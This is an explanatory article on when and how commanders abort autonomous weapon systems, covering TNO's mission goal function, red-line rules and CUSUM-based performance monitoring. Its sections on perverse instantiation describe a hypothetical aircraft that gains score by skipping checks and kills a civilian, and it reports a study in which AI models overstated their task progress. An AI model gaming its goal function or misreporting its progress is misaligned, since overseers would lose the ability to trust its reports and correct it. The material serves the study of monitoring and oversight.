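# Aborting a Misbehaving Autonomous Military System: Performance Monitoring, Malfunction Detection and the Commander's Abort Authority

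## Autonomous military systems and what it means to abort one

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Examples include some of the guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, and munitions that circle over an area until they find a radar to dive on. Aborting such a system means ending a mission or an attack already under way. A commander might do so because the system is achieving far less than expected, because a part has broken, or because the system is about to attack something its orders forbid it to attack. In each case, a person or device must first detect the problem. In a 2019 framework from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the system does much of this itself by estimating its own performance, and the commander uses those estimates to decide when to abort.

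The definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It is only a national definition. International forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's own push to put AI into weapons has exposed the same gap.

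The American wording may also be replaced soon. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSIS wants the new text to cover the software that assigns targets to many drones, as well as the drones themselves. An abort would then have to reach a program that may be directing hundreds of aircraft at once, which is a different problem from recalling a single aircraft.

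### Who picks the target

Whether a weapon is autonomous under the directive depends on the part people play in choosing its targets and has little to do with technical sophistication. Phalanx and Goalkeeper, two ship-defence guns from the 1970s, use no AI. Schraagen explains in *Bounded Autonomy* that they still meet the definition because, once a person switches them on, they search for, track and fire at whatever matches a preset profile of speed and angle of approach, including friendly objects.

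By contrast, a remotely piloted aircraft has an operator who is not on board but actively controls it, usually through a camera and a radio link, and decides when to strike. Most drones in the war in Ukraine are remotely piloted. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single small strike drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. If jamming or terrain cuts the link, most such drones fall or drift off course. To stop an attack, the pilot only has to hold fire or steer away. Aborting an autonomous weapon is harder mostly because its attack goes ahead unless a person or some part of the system prevents it.

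A fire-and-forget missile falls between the two and confuses people most often, because nobody steers it after launch and it can look more autonomous than a drone with a crew of six. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes it from an autonomous weapon by the order of events. A human chooses the missile's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a human activates it. Because a human chooses the target, the Department of Defense classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous.

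That boundary is not always clear. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if a person chooses a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not if they choose only a type, such as any tank of a certain model. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, released 40 submunitions that could each pick out an armoured vehicle on their own, but it counted as semi-autonomous because a person had chosen the formation. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive classes these as semi-autonomous provided that crews follow procedures which make it likely that the seeker will have only the chosen targets in view when it switches on. A weapon's class can therefore depend on how people use it as well as on its design.

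### What supervision adds

An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon system whose operator can end an attack before unacceptable damage occurs. In the usual shorthand, given by the Congressional Research Service, a human "in the loop" selects the targets, a human "on the loop" watches and can halt an attack, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, and Aegis, the US Navy's equivalent for ships, both have automatic modes for raids too large for people to handle, and both can revert quickly to human control. CNAS notes that the ability to revert quickly matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

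Schraagen firmly reads the American text as saying that supervision does not make a weapon less autonomous, because the weapon still selects targets on its own even if an operator can override it. NATO's definition of autonomy, by contrast, requires that a system function "without outside intervention". Supervision gives the operator a chance to stop the weapon, but the American definition requires that the operator be able to do so in time. An operator who can stop the weapon only after it has hit a bus does not meet that requirement. To intervene in time, the operator needs to know that something is wrong and have enough time and a communication channel to act.

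Some autonomous weapons have no human supervisor, and US policy does not require one for all of them. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine, with no human oversight after activation. CNAS considers the risk of it hitting the wrong target to have been extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. These conditions provided protection against mistaken attacks that would otherwise have depended on the ability to abort.

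The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a small American weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests but never entered service, partly because there was no affordable way for an operator to intervene. According to CNAS, defence leaders thought the risk of an unintended engagement was too high, and that it rose with the search area or the length of the mission. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. A data link would have let an operator send the weapon further instructions, but it would also have added cost and given an enemy something new to interfere with.

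### A mission from goals to return

An invented example illustrates the stages of a mission. An uncrewed aircraft, loosely modelled on LOCAAS, flies a four-hour mission to search 40 sites for radar vehicles, which it may attack. Its base is one hour away. It is expected to handle 90 per cent of the sites correctly, or 36 of the 40, meaning that it recognises a radar vehicle where there is one and leaves the site alone where there is not. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real aircraft.

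A commander is responsible for the mission and sets its goals, which here are to find and destroy radar vehicles at the listed sites. The system must do this within limits. It must stay inside a given area, attack only radar vehicles and keep enough fuel to get home. The system then proposes a course of action, which is a sequence of actions meant to serve the goals. In this case it would be a route, an order in which to visit the sites and rules for when to attack, accompanied by the prediction of 90 per cent.

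Next, the commander approves or refuses the plan. Refusing at this point is a veto, and it does little harm because the aircraft is on the ground, no one is in danger, and the planners can try again. "Abort" refers to stopping the mission after approval, which means leaving sites unsearched, wasting the fuel already burnt, and finding somewhere for an armed aircraft in the air to go.

During execution, the aircraft flies out and works through its sites while an operator watches over a data link. The system is operator-supervised as long as the link holds and the operator can act in time. An abort at this stage can end the whole mission. The aircraft then goes to a fallback state, such as holding fire, circling or flying home. An order to hold fire takes effect at once if it arrives and the system obeys it, but an order to return leaves the aircraft flying for another hour with the problem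 unresolved. Shutting down may be sensible for a gun on a ship's deck, but it would make the aircraft crash.

When the aircraft finds what looks like a radar vehicle, a second, much shorter sequence starts within the first. In this sequence, which soldiers call the kill chain, the system detects an object, classifies it, selects it as a target and attacks. The operator can abort the attack at any step before the weapon leaves the aircraft and let the mission continue to the next site. After release, the operator would have to stop the munition itself, and nobody steers a fire-and-forget munition.

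On the return leg, the aircraft has no more sites to search, but it may still be carrying weapons and may still be faulty. Aborting at this stage means changing its destination or landing it before it reaches the base.

The abort window is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the last moment at which an abort can prevent harm. For a whole mission, it might last hours, as when an engine slowly loses oil. For a single attack, it may last a few seconds, or there may be no window at all if the first detectable sign is the explosion. The system itself can also start an abort. The Department of Defense requires that a system unable to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended either end the attack or get further input from an operator.

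### Shortfalls, faults and breaches

The directive defines failure very broadly, as any loss of intended function or inability to perform as intended. The causes it lists include human error, a confusing interface, coding mistakes, poor communications, cyberattack, tampering in the supply chain, jamming, false signals, decoys, and situations that nobody anticipated. By this definition, the 40-site aircraft fails if its operator types in the wrong coordinates. It also fails if the enemy parks plywood radars at half the sites and the aircraft attacks them, even though every part of the aircraft works properly.

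The definition covers "actual or perceived" loss of function, so it includes a working system that appears to be broken. This seems right, since a commander may recall a system because of how it appears. The Department of Defense adds that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all attacks. A rule that required an abort at the slightest doubt would be very safe, but it would make the weapon useless to commanders.

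A definition this wide is useful for assigning responsibility, but it is a poor basis for an alarm because a jammed receiver, a tired operator and a plywood decoy radar have no common symptom. Sorting misbehaviour by what an observer could see helps with detection.

A shortfall is performance well below what was predicted when the commander approved the plan. Suppose the 40-site aircraft has handled 13 of its first 20 sites correctly, when the prediction was about 18. Detecting a shortfall means comparing a running estimate of performance with the prediction. This is slow because one mishandled site is almost no evidence of a shortfall when the plan allowed for four. It also requires a way to tell, in flight, which sites the aircraft handled correctly.

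A component fault occurs when a part no longer works as it should, such as a camera that has iced over, a fuel pump losing pressure, or a navigation receiver that has drifted. The detector compares the part's behaviour with its normal behaviour, or with that of another part that measures the same thing. It does not need information about the mission and can raise an alarm before the aircraft reaches its first site.

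A breach is an action that conflicts with the goals the commander gave the system or with a fixed limit on the mission, such as an attack outside the permitted area. A single breach is enough to justify an abort, so the detector has to check each action against those goals and limits rather than average performance over many actions. To prevent harm, it has to do this before the weapon is released.

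These categories overlap, often because one causes another. The iced camera is a fault that produces a shortfall a few sites later. But each can also occur alone. Decoys can lower performance even when every component passes its checks. A dead backup radio is a fault, but it doesn't affect the mission unless the main radio fails. And an aircraft can handle 39 sites correctly, three more than predicted, and at the remaining one attack a vehicle on the wrong side of the boundary. If that vehicle was a radar, the breach will raise a score that only counts radars destroyed.

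Navigation errors are worse because they can hide a breach. Suppose the receiver has drifted by two kilometres. The aircraft crosses the boundary while its position reading still places it inside, and a rule check that relies on the same reading approves the attack. The breach detector is working as designed but finds nothing. Comparing the reading with a second navigation source would have caught the error, but that comparison detects faults and contains no rules about boundaries.

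Even the 90 per cent figure obscures something of this kind. It allows four mishandled sites and counts an overlooked radar vehicle the same as a destroyed civilian lorry. Overlooking four radars would be disappointing but ordinary. The performance estimate would still meet the 90 per cent target exactly if the aircraft overlooked three radars and destroyed one lorry, an unintended engagement that should have been stopped.

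## The mission goal function and the expectation it sets

A commander can judge that a mission is falling short only if someone has stated beforehand, in terms a machine can compute, what it should achieve. Elands, Huizing and three TNO colleagues, who set out the 2019 framework in the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator*, argue that armed forces often fail to do this. Commanders use words to translate goals into actions, and their measures of performance tend to count effort, such as sorties flown or munitions dropped. By those measures, the 40-site aircraft would be doing well as long as it kept flying and firing.

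Their remedy is a mission goal function, a mathematical function that weighs a mission's goals and constraints and gives every possible outcome a value. They illustrate it with a self-driving car that balances travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety, each with its own weight. The same car would take a different route if the weights or the traffic were different.

In *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, a forerunner of the framework, Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) want people to specify how much each outcome is worth, and machines to assess themselves well enough to handle failures that nobody wrote a procedure for. They consider the alternative, a list of instructions for every situation, unfeasible because the number of combinations of situation and action becomes too large.

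### From lawmakers to the aircraft

In the framework, lawmakers set ethical and legal goals, including the laws of war, which should apply to any military operation. When a government sanctions a particular mission, it and the military authorities together add strategic goals and the rules of engagement, which state when and against whom troops may use force. The commander turns these goals and rules into the mission goal function. If lawmakers have supplied no ethical goals, the commander may write those too, under time pressure if necessary, and the legislature can evaluate the choices.

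For the 40-site mission, lawmakers would decide how heavily harm to civilians counts. The rules of engagement would set the limits on area and targets. The commander would decide how much a correctly handled site is worth compared with, say, fuel.

The system then estimates the current state of the world, predicts how its possible actions would change that state, and ranks the candidate courses of action. The commander can ask what the function would lead to in hypothetical scenarios. The system explains the best course of action, and the commander approves or vetoes it. During the mission, the system supplies performance estimates, which are running figures for how well it is achieving the mission goals.

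Under the article's framework, the commander or an operator can abort if performance is "well below expectations" or if the mission goal function is breached, for example because components are malfunctioning. Anyone who intervenes is accountable for doing so.

The system must never change its own goal function, which is kept separate from the software that works out how to achieve the goals. Elands and colleagues note that in older designs the manufacturer's programmers often embed the goals in the code, where they are hard to inspect or update. The separation also helps with aborts, because the commander has a statement of the goals that does not depend on the software whose behaviour is in doubt.

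### Ranking the plans

The article describes the ranking in words. Its average-case version amounts to this formula:

$$V(c) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid c) \sum_{i} w_i \, g_i(o)$$

Here *c* is a course of action and *o* is one of its possible outcomes, which has probability *P(o | c)* if the system follows that course. Each *g* is a score, from 0 to 1, for how well the outcome meets one goal, and each *w* is the weight of that goal. The inner sum gives the value of a single outcome, and the outer sum averages those values, weighted by probability.

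An "outcome" here includes how the system got there. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) assign values to a starting state, an action and a resulting state together, and the TNO framework, which Kester co-wrote, does much the same. A function that scored only the end state would give the same result whether an aircraft stayed inside the permitted area to destroy a radar or crossed the boundary to reach it. Aliman and Kester also allow nonlinear scores, so the first few radars destroyed can count for more than the last few.

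Suppose the commander of the 40-site mission gives a weight of 0.8 to the share of sites handled correctly and 0.2 to the share of the fuel reserve left on landing. The system compares two plans. In the high plan, the aircraft flies at an altitude where it sees well in clear weather but badly through cloud. In the low plan, it flies under any cloud but has a poorer viewing angle and burns more fuel. The figures are invented, and the site counts are averages for each kind of weather.

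| Plan | Weather | Probability | Sites correct | Reserve left | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Clear | 80% | 38 of 40 | 50% | 0.86 |
| High | Cloud | 20% | 28 of 40 | 50% | 0.66 |
| Low | Clear | 80% | 35 of 40 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Low | Cloud | 20% | 33 of 40 | 40% | 0.74 |

In clear weather, for instance, the high plan scores 0.8 × 0.95 for the sites plus 0.2 × 0.5 for the fuel, or 0.86. Averaged over the weather, the high plan scores 0.82 and the low plan about 0.77, so the system proposes the high plan. Worst-case ranking, which the article mentions as another option, compares only each plan's lowest score, which is 0.66 for the high plan and 0.74 for the low plan, so the system would propose the low plan.

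Worst-case ranking ignores probability. In this example it would choose the low plan even if the chance of cloud were one in a thousand, whereas the average favours the high plan until cloud is more likely than not. Taken literally, worst-case ranking may not separate the plans, since an aircraft can crash on any route. The average has the opposite weakness, because a rare disaster barely lowers it. The article does not choose between the two methods, so a commander would need to know which one the system used. Approving the high plan means accepting that one mission in five will probably go rather badly.

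### The expectation as a range

If the commander approves the high plan, the expected average is 36 sites (0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × 28), which is the 90 per cent prediction used earlier for this aircraft.

The article does not define the "expectations" that performance must fall below, but the system already produced them when it ranked the plans, because it had to give each possible result a probability. The probabilities at the time the commander approved the plan form a predicted range. A result well below that range suggests a shortfall, while one that is slightly below average but still within the range is ordinary bad luck.

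The simplest way to get a range from the 90 per cent figure is to treat each site as a separate trial with a 90 per cent chance of success. The aircraft would then handle at least 33 of the 40 sites correctly in about 96 per cent of missions, so a commander might reasonably start to worry if it handled only 32 or fewer correctly.

For the high plan, this would be a mistake, because cloud affects all the sites together and so splits the results into two groups. In clear weather, with a 95 per cent chance of getting each site right, the aircraft would get between 36 and 40 right in about 95 per cent of missions. In cloud, with a 70 per cent chance at each site, it would get between 22 and 33 right in about 96 per cent of missions. A commander who worried at 32 or fewer correct sites would therefore worry in about 19 per cent of missions in which nothing was wrong, nearly all of them cloudy.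 The same commander would accept 33 correct sites in clear weather, well below the 36 to 40 expected.

The expectation therefore has to depend on conditions. An aircraft that has handled 13 of its first 20 sites correctly is close to the 14 predicted for the high plan in cloud, but far below the 19 predicted in clear weather. Statistical tests can help separate a real shortfall from bad luck, provided they use the prediction for the actual conditions.

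The expectation also has to stay fixed. A system that replans during the mission will make new predictions, and if its camera is icing over, it may predict steadily worse performance. The aircraft might then match its latest forecast exactly, even as its performance declines. The commander needs to compare its performance with the forecast that accompanied the approved plan.

The low plan has an advantage that its score does not reflect. It predicts 35 correct sites in clear weather and 33 in cloud, so the weather would explain very little of a bad run. The commander would give up 1.4 correct sites on average, but the resulting expectation would make real trouble easier to see. The choice of plan therefore affects how well monitoring can work, although the framework treats ranking and monitoring as separate steps.

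### High scores for bad conduct

All of this assumes that the goal function measures what people care about. The function in the example does not, because it counts a destroyed civilian lorry the same as any other mishandled site, as does the 90 per cent figure.

Suppose the aircraft normally makes a second pass over each suspected radar before attacking. If it skips the second passes, it lands with 65 per cent of its fuel reserve instead of 50, which adds 0.03 to its score. On one occasion, because it skipped the second pass, it destroys a lorry and kills the driver, which lowers the score by 0.02. In clear weather the mission's value still rises from 0.86 to 0.87, so the aircraft's performance estimate improves.

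Neither ground for an abort would apply. With 37 sites correct, the aircraft is well inside its predicted range, so there is no shortfall. It has also complied with the mission goal function, which values skipping the second passes more highly than making them. The commander might have vetoed the plan at the start, but only if the explanation mentioned second passes or the commander thought to ask.

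Researchers call this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", meaning that a system meets its stated goal in a way that violates the intention behind it. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019), which the TNO article cites, repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Aliman and Kester blame badly chosen goals and the habit of valuing end states without considering how people would feel about the events that lead to them. No component has failed in such a case, so inspecting the components does not help.

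The natural fix is to add a term for harm. The *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (2025) scores unintended harm by its severity and likelihood, taking account of time, space and force. A score of that kind could serve as the term, but somebody would still have to choose its weight. Suppose lawmakers set a penalty of 1.0 for destroying a civilian vehicle, equal to the total the mission can otherwise score. The formula multiplies that penalty by its probability, so a 1 per cent risk of destroying a vehicle subtracts only 0.01. Handling a site correctly adds 0.02, so the system would attack unless the risk rose above 2 per cent.

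Any finite weight sets an exchange rate of this kind between radars and civilian lives. That is uncomfortable but not obviously wrong, since the law of armed conflict also weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage and prohibits attacks where the harm would be excessive. The framework at least makes the exchange rate explicit and lets lawmakers set it instead of a programmer or a tired officer.

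Harm terms also cover only the harms that someone thought of. In their paper on requisite variety, Aliman and Kester treat this as a security problem because an attacker can look for a factor that matters to people but is missing from the function, and build a situation around it. If the function ignored bystanders, for example, an enemy could park a real radar beside a school. A plywood decoy instead fools the sensors, so it would work even if the function were perfect.

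Elands and colleagues want governments to publish their ethical goal functions so that NGOs, allies and courts can inspect them. These reviewers would probably catch an omission as crude as the missing lorry, but publication would also help an enemy look for subtler ones.

### Adding red lines

Another option is a system built only on fixed rules. Elands and colleagues reject it, although they grant that rules are easy to read and that violations are usually clear. Such a system would need a rule for every situation, and it would still have to weigh rules against each other when they conflicted. But near the end of the article they suggest a combination in which designers hard-code some rules, such as the rules of engagement, as a "red line".

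The system would then rank only the courses of action that the rules permit. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) uses moral philosophy to arrive at the same structure, in which an agent should maximise utility only among ethical actions. A rule against attacking without a second pass would exclude the plan that killed the lorry driver before the ranking began, however high its score.

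Red lines also make breaches much easier to detect. A goal function alone forbids nothing, because it only ranks actions from better to worse. To show that an action did not comply with it, an observer would have to find a better action the system could have taken. This means repeating the system's calculation, possibly with data from the same faulty sensors. Checking a red line can be as simple as checking whether the aircraft made a second pass. Without red lines, a commander probably could not use the breach ground during a mission unless the system did something obviously bizarre.

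The authors concede that hard-coded rules may lead to less useful solutions. In the example, the second passes lose 0.03 on every mission, even those over empty desert. Rules can also forbid the right action. TNO's *Developing moral models for AI systems* gives the example of a driver who pulls over illegally to let an ambulance through. Similarly, the nearest safe place to land an aircraft with a failing engine might be just across its boundary.

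For an armed aircraft, red lines still seem worth the lost fuel. The loss is modest and planners can calculate it beforehand, while the commander can't undo a mistaken attack. But as with harm terms, someone has to think of each red line first.

### What TNO changed and tested

The 2019 paper said that its claims "remain to be validated through scientific research" and proposed a research agenda. TNO has since revised the framework considerably and tested parts of it.

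*Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), a position paper for an international summit on military AI, makes the goal function optional. It gives the early decisions to a team that includes lawyers, legislators, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and NGOs. The team assesses the risks of a specific system in a specific setting, defines goals and values, and then decides whether the system needs a "harm model" and, if so, what kind. A set of rules may be enough for a fairly predictable system such as the Goalkeeper ship-defence gun. The paper reserves a full mathematical model for complex, fast situations in which nobody could intervene in time.

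They also state that any such model is only an approximation. If the function and the system's model of the world do not cover the situation, the human operator must take over and decide whether to continue. This is in effect a third reason to intervene, because a system in unfamiliar circumstances might show neither a shortfall nor a breach.

Their own example shows how hard that could be. Dozens of small drones carrying grenades attack a UN compound while villagers are walking towards it for shelter. The commander shoots down only the drones that are not above the refugees, until her video fails. She then switches the counter-drone system to fully automatic, because it still receives data from her observation drone and was designed not to shoot down drones flying above people. Then rocket artillery gathers in the village, which the function may not cover. The commander learns of this from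 refugees arriving at the compound, not from the system. She would also have to take back control without the video whose loss made her hand it over.

In a later chapter, in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2024) reduce the goal function's role further, to one of 15 methods and functions alongside training soldiers, choosing training data and putting a fence around the machine. They define a goal function broadly enough to include logical rules, which weakens the original contrast between the two. They also warn that no method guarantees good behaviour in every situation, that people may believe a system shares their values when it only partly does, and that it is difficult to ensure that people and machines notice a violation in time.

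The paper's table of methods lists a response time of more than a day for the ethical goal function. If that is right, a commander who discovered midway through a four-hour mission that the function was wrong could not correct it before the aircraft landed, and could only take over or abort.

The most direct test of a goal function concerned cars. Gros, Kester and colleagues recruited 89 people on a university campus, most of them students, for *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, published in December 2025. Each participant saw 24 road dilemmas and chose one of two actions the car could take, or neither. The outcomes differed in physical and psychological harm, the victim's age and responsibility for the danger, the legality of the car's action and environmental damage. The researchers used these choices to estimate the goal function's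 weights.

Their model has the same structure as a goal function with a red line. A fixed rule selects the outcome in the less severe category of physical harm, and a weighted sum determines the choice when both outcomes are in the same category. The weighted sums correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of choices between the two actions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But in the main experiment, the two outcomes in each dilemma were always in the same category, so it did not test the fixed rule, which came from a pilot study.

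The result shows that researchers can extract usable weights from people's choices, but 63.8 per cent would be a weak basis for decisions about force. Agreement among the participants was also low, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues reply that people legitimately hold different values and that the function represents a central tendency. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but lawmakers would still have to decide whose weights to use.

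The weights also changed with the stakes. In life-threatening dilemmas, the estimated penalty for harming a person with no responsibility was larger than the penalty for severe psychological trauma (1.89 against 1.54). In minor dilemmas, the order reversed (0.72 against 1.99). A function with one fixed set of weights could therefore suit one part of a mission but not another. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026), a thesis that draws on the same research, reports that presenting scenarios in more immersive formats led people to focus more on outcomes.

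Answers to questions about weapons may be equally unstable. In *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* (Verdiesen and Dignum, 2023), expert panels discussed such a scenario, and the discussion changed which options they found acceptable.

Gros and colleagues plan to show people simulated decisions and the reasons for them, and ask whether the decisions are acceptable. On the military side, TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* describes a prototype system for delegating tasks to robots and a laboratory test that measures the degree of human control. This is different from measuring how reliably a performance estimate warns a commander that a mission is going wrong.

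## Detecting that a system performs below expectation

An aircraft that normally handles 90 per cent of its sites correctly will still have bad runs. If the commander aborts after every bad run, many good missions will be lost, but waiting for certainty might let a faulty aircraft finish most of its list. Factory inspectors face the same choice when a machine produces several bad parts in a row, and the standard statistical methods come from factory inspection.

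### Adding up the evidence

The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War. An inspector using it examines items one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, instead of fixing the number of items in advance.

The test compares two hypotheses. For the 40-site aircraft, let the normal success rate be 0.9 and the degraded rate 0.6, and treat each site as a separate trial. A success is then two-thirds as probable from a degraded aircraft as from a normal one (0.6 against 0.9), and a failure is four times as probable (0.4 against 0.1). Multiplying these ratios over all the sites so far gives the weight of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a running total, to which each success and each failure adds a fixed amount:

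$$\text{success: } \ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} \approx -0.41 \qquad \text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx +1.39$$

Each failure raises the inspector's running total by more than three successes lower it. The inspector concludes "degraded" if the total reaches an upper limit and "normal" if it reaches a lower one. Limits of about +2.94 and −2.94 keep the chance of calling a normal system degraded, or a degraded system normal, near 5 per cent. An aircraft with 13 successes and 7 failures has a total of about 4.4, well past the upper limit.

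Wald's test assumes that the aircraft was either normal or degraded all along, but a camera can ice over halfway through a mission. A healthy aircraft's total falls by 0.23 per site on average, so it would be about −4.5 after 20 sites if the inspector kept adding. New failures would have to bring the total back to zero before they counted against the aircraft.

E. S. Page, a Cambridge statistician, solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. Its total never drops below zero:

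$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + x_n)$$

Here *x* is the −0.41 or +1.39 from the latest site, and the chart raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2017) describes CUSUM as a Wald test that restarts whenever the total would fall below zero. A long run of good results therefore does not delay the alarm if the aircraft's performance later drops.

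With a threshold of 3, any three failures within five sites trigger the alarm. With a threshold of 5, it takes four failures in five sites, or five in nine.

### Trading false alarms against delay

A degraded aircraft adds an average of 0.6 × (−0.41) + 0.4 × 1.39 = 0.31 to the total per site. Dividing the threshold by this gain gives the approximate delay before the alarm, which is about 10 sites for a threshold of 3 and 16 for a threshold of 5.

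If counting starts at any given site, a normal aircraft has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching the threshold of 3 and causing a false alarm. A total of 3 means that the recent results are *e*³, or about 20, times as probable from a degraded aircraft as from a normal one. For a degraded aircraft, the probabilities of all the sequences of results that reach this ratio add up to at most 1. Each of those sequences is at most one-twentieth as probable for a normal aircraft, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 in 20.

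The statistician Gary Lorden built on this argument in 1971. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives the resulting lower bound on the average time to a false alarm as *e* to the power of the threshold, which is about 20 sites for a threshold of 3 and 148 for a threshold of 5. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, a planner can also start from the required average and set the threshold to its logarithm.

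The bound is only a floor. Solving the equations for this particular chart gives much longer averages:

| Threshold | Average delay in detecting a fall to 0.6 | Guaranteed average time to a false alarm | Calculated average time to a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a normal 40-site mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 sites | 20 sites | 190 sites | 18% |
| 5 | 16 sites | 148 sites | 1,250 sites | 2% |

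If the aircraft spends an hour flying each way, it has two hours for its 40 sites, or three minutes per site. With a threshold of 3, performance is then degraded for half an hour before the alarm, and with a threshold of 5, for 48 minutes. If the fault begins after site 25, only 15 sites are left, so the mission may well end before the chart with a threshold of 5 raises an alarm.

Severe faults are much easier to detect. An aircraft that failed at every site would set off the alarm after three sites at the lower threshold and four at the higher. But if the success rate fell only to 0.8, the chart with the lower threshold would take about 34 sites on average to raise the alarm, which is most of the mission. No choice of threshold fixes this, because a short mission produces too few results to prove a moderate fault. The commander has to decide beforehand whether to act on weaker evidence or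 tolerate moderate faults.

The average time to a false alarm is also an awkward measure for a mission of fixed length. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a method with a long average can still raise early false alarms quite often. They also limit the chance of a false alarm within a given number of observations to that number divided by the guaranteed average.

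The same limit holds for CUSUM, because a false alarm has to start at one of the 40 sites. To guarantee at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the planner would need a guaranteed average of 800 sites before one occurs, which means a threshold of 6.7 and a detection delay of about 21 sites. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) derives thresholds for a fixed number of observations, which better suit a mission with a known list of sites. The general guarantee requires a higher threshold, and so a longer delay, than the calculated figures show to be necessary.

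### Who scores the sites

All these figures depend on someone being able to tell, soon after each site, whether the aircraft handled it correctly. The aircraft's own log is not reliable evidence of this, because if the camera misses a radar vehicle, the log will record an empty site and a success.

Suppose the aircraft records half of its failures as successes. A fall to 60 per cent then looks like a fall to 80 per cent, and the delay at a threshold of 3 rises from 10 sites to 34. Planners who knew about the bias could adjust the chart for it, but the delay would still be roughly twice as long as with accurate scores.

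The scores should therefore come from elsewhere, such as an operator reviewing the images or a second aircraft with a different sensor. This takes time and people. If the operator can check only every other site, the aircraft must fly 20 sites to get ten checked, which takes an hour. If the scores arrive 15 minutes late, the alarm is also delayed by 15 minutes.

The scores can measure either execution or effects. Execution monitoring checks whether the system carried out its actions, such as whether the aircraft flew the route, pointed its camera at the site and released its weapon. Effects monitoring checks whether those actions achieved what the commander wanted. Execution data arrive quickly and are fairly reliable because they come from the aircraft's own machinery. Effects are harder to establish. If a radar goes silent after an attack, the weapon may have destroyed it, or its crew may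 have switched it off.

A shortfall is judged by effects, so a chart of weapons released would not show it. Such a chart resembles the measures of effort that Elands and colleagues criticise. Execution data are still useful for finding the cause. If the aircraft missed its turns, the problem is probably on board. If it did everything correctly and the radars kept transmitting, the cause is more likely to be the weapon, the target list or the enemy.

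Current AI models often confuse the two. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models each control a simulated household robot through 100 tasks. In about half the runs, the simulator interfered without sending an error message, for example by making the robot drop an object. Late in the runs, the models overestimated how much of the task they had completed by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. They often reported progress when an action had changed nothing relevant to the task.

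In one run, the robot dropped a piece of bread it was supposed to eat. The model reported progress with 88 per cent confidence based on the empty hand, although the bread was visible on the floor and the robot's hunger level had not changed. A weapon system that treated an empty weapon rack as a destroyed target would make the same mistake. A household simulation can't show how often a military system would do this, but the models had the evidence they needed to detect the failure.

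### Weather, decoys and wrong forecasts

Even accurate scores show only that results are worse than the baseline. Under the high plan from the earlier example, a healthy aircraft handles 70 per cent of sites correctly in cloud. If the chart still uses the clear-weather figure of 90 per cent as normal, the aircraft will set off the alarm at a threshold of 3 after about 15 sites on average, not much later than if its performance had really fallen to 60 per cent.

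Small forecasting errors also make false alarms more frequent. If the true success rate of a healthy aircraft is 85 per cent instead of the forecast 90, the average number of sites before a false alarm drops from 190 to about 67. Plywood decoys can produce the same scores as an iced camera. Failures from cloud or decoys also tend to come in clusters, which will register on the chart as strong evidence of a fault.

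Using the right baseline for the conditions removes some of these false alarms but makes real faults harder to detect. In cloud, the chart would have to distinguish a normal rate of 0.7 from a degraded rate of 0.6, and 40 sites are far too few for that. Comparing several aircraft that fly in the same weather would probably help more, because cloud would lower all their scores while an iced camera would lower only one. If decoys lower the score, however, the aircraft really is falling short of the mission's goals, and the commander may want to abort whatever the cause.

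Conformal test martingales do not need a forecast. They rank each new observation, such as how closely a vehicle matches the target library, among the earlier ones. While conditions stay the same, every rank is equally likely. The method places imaginary bets against this, and its winnings grow large only if the ranks stop being random. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), an alarm signals "accumulated evidence of distributional change", and the response is a separate decision.

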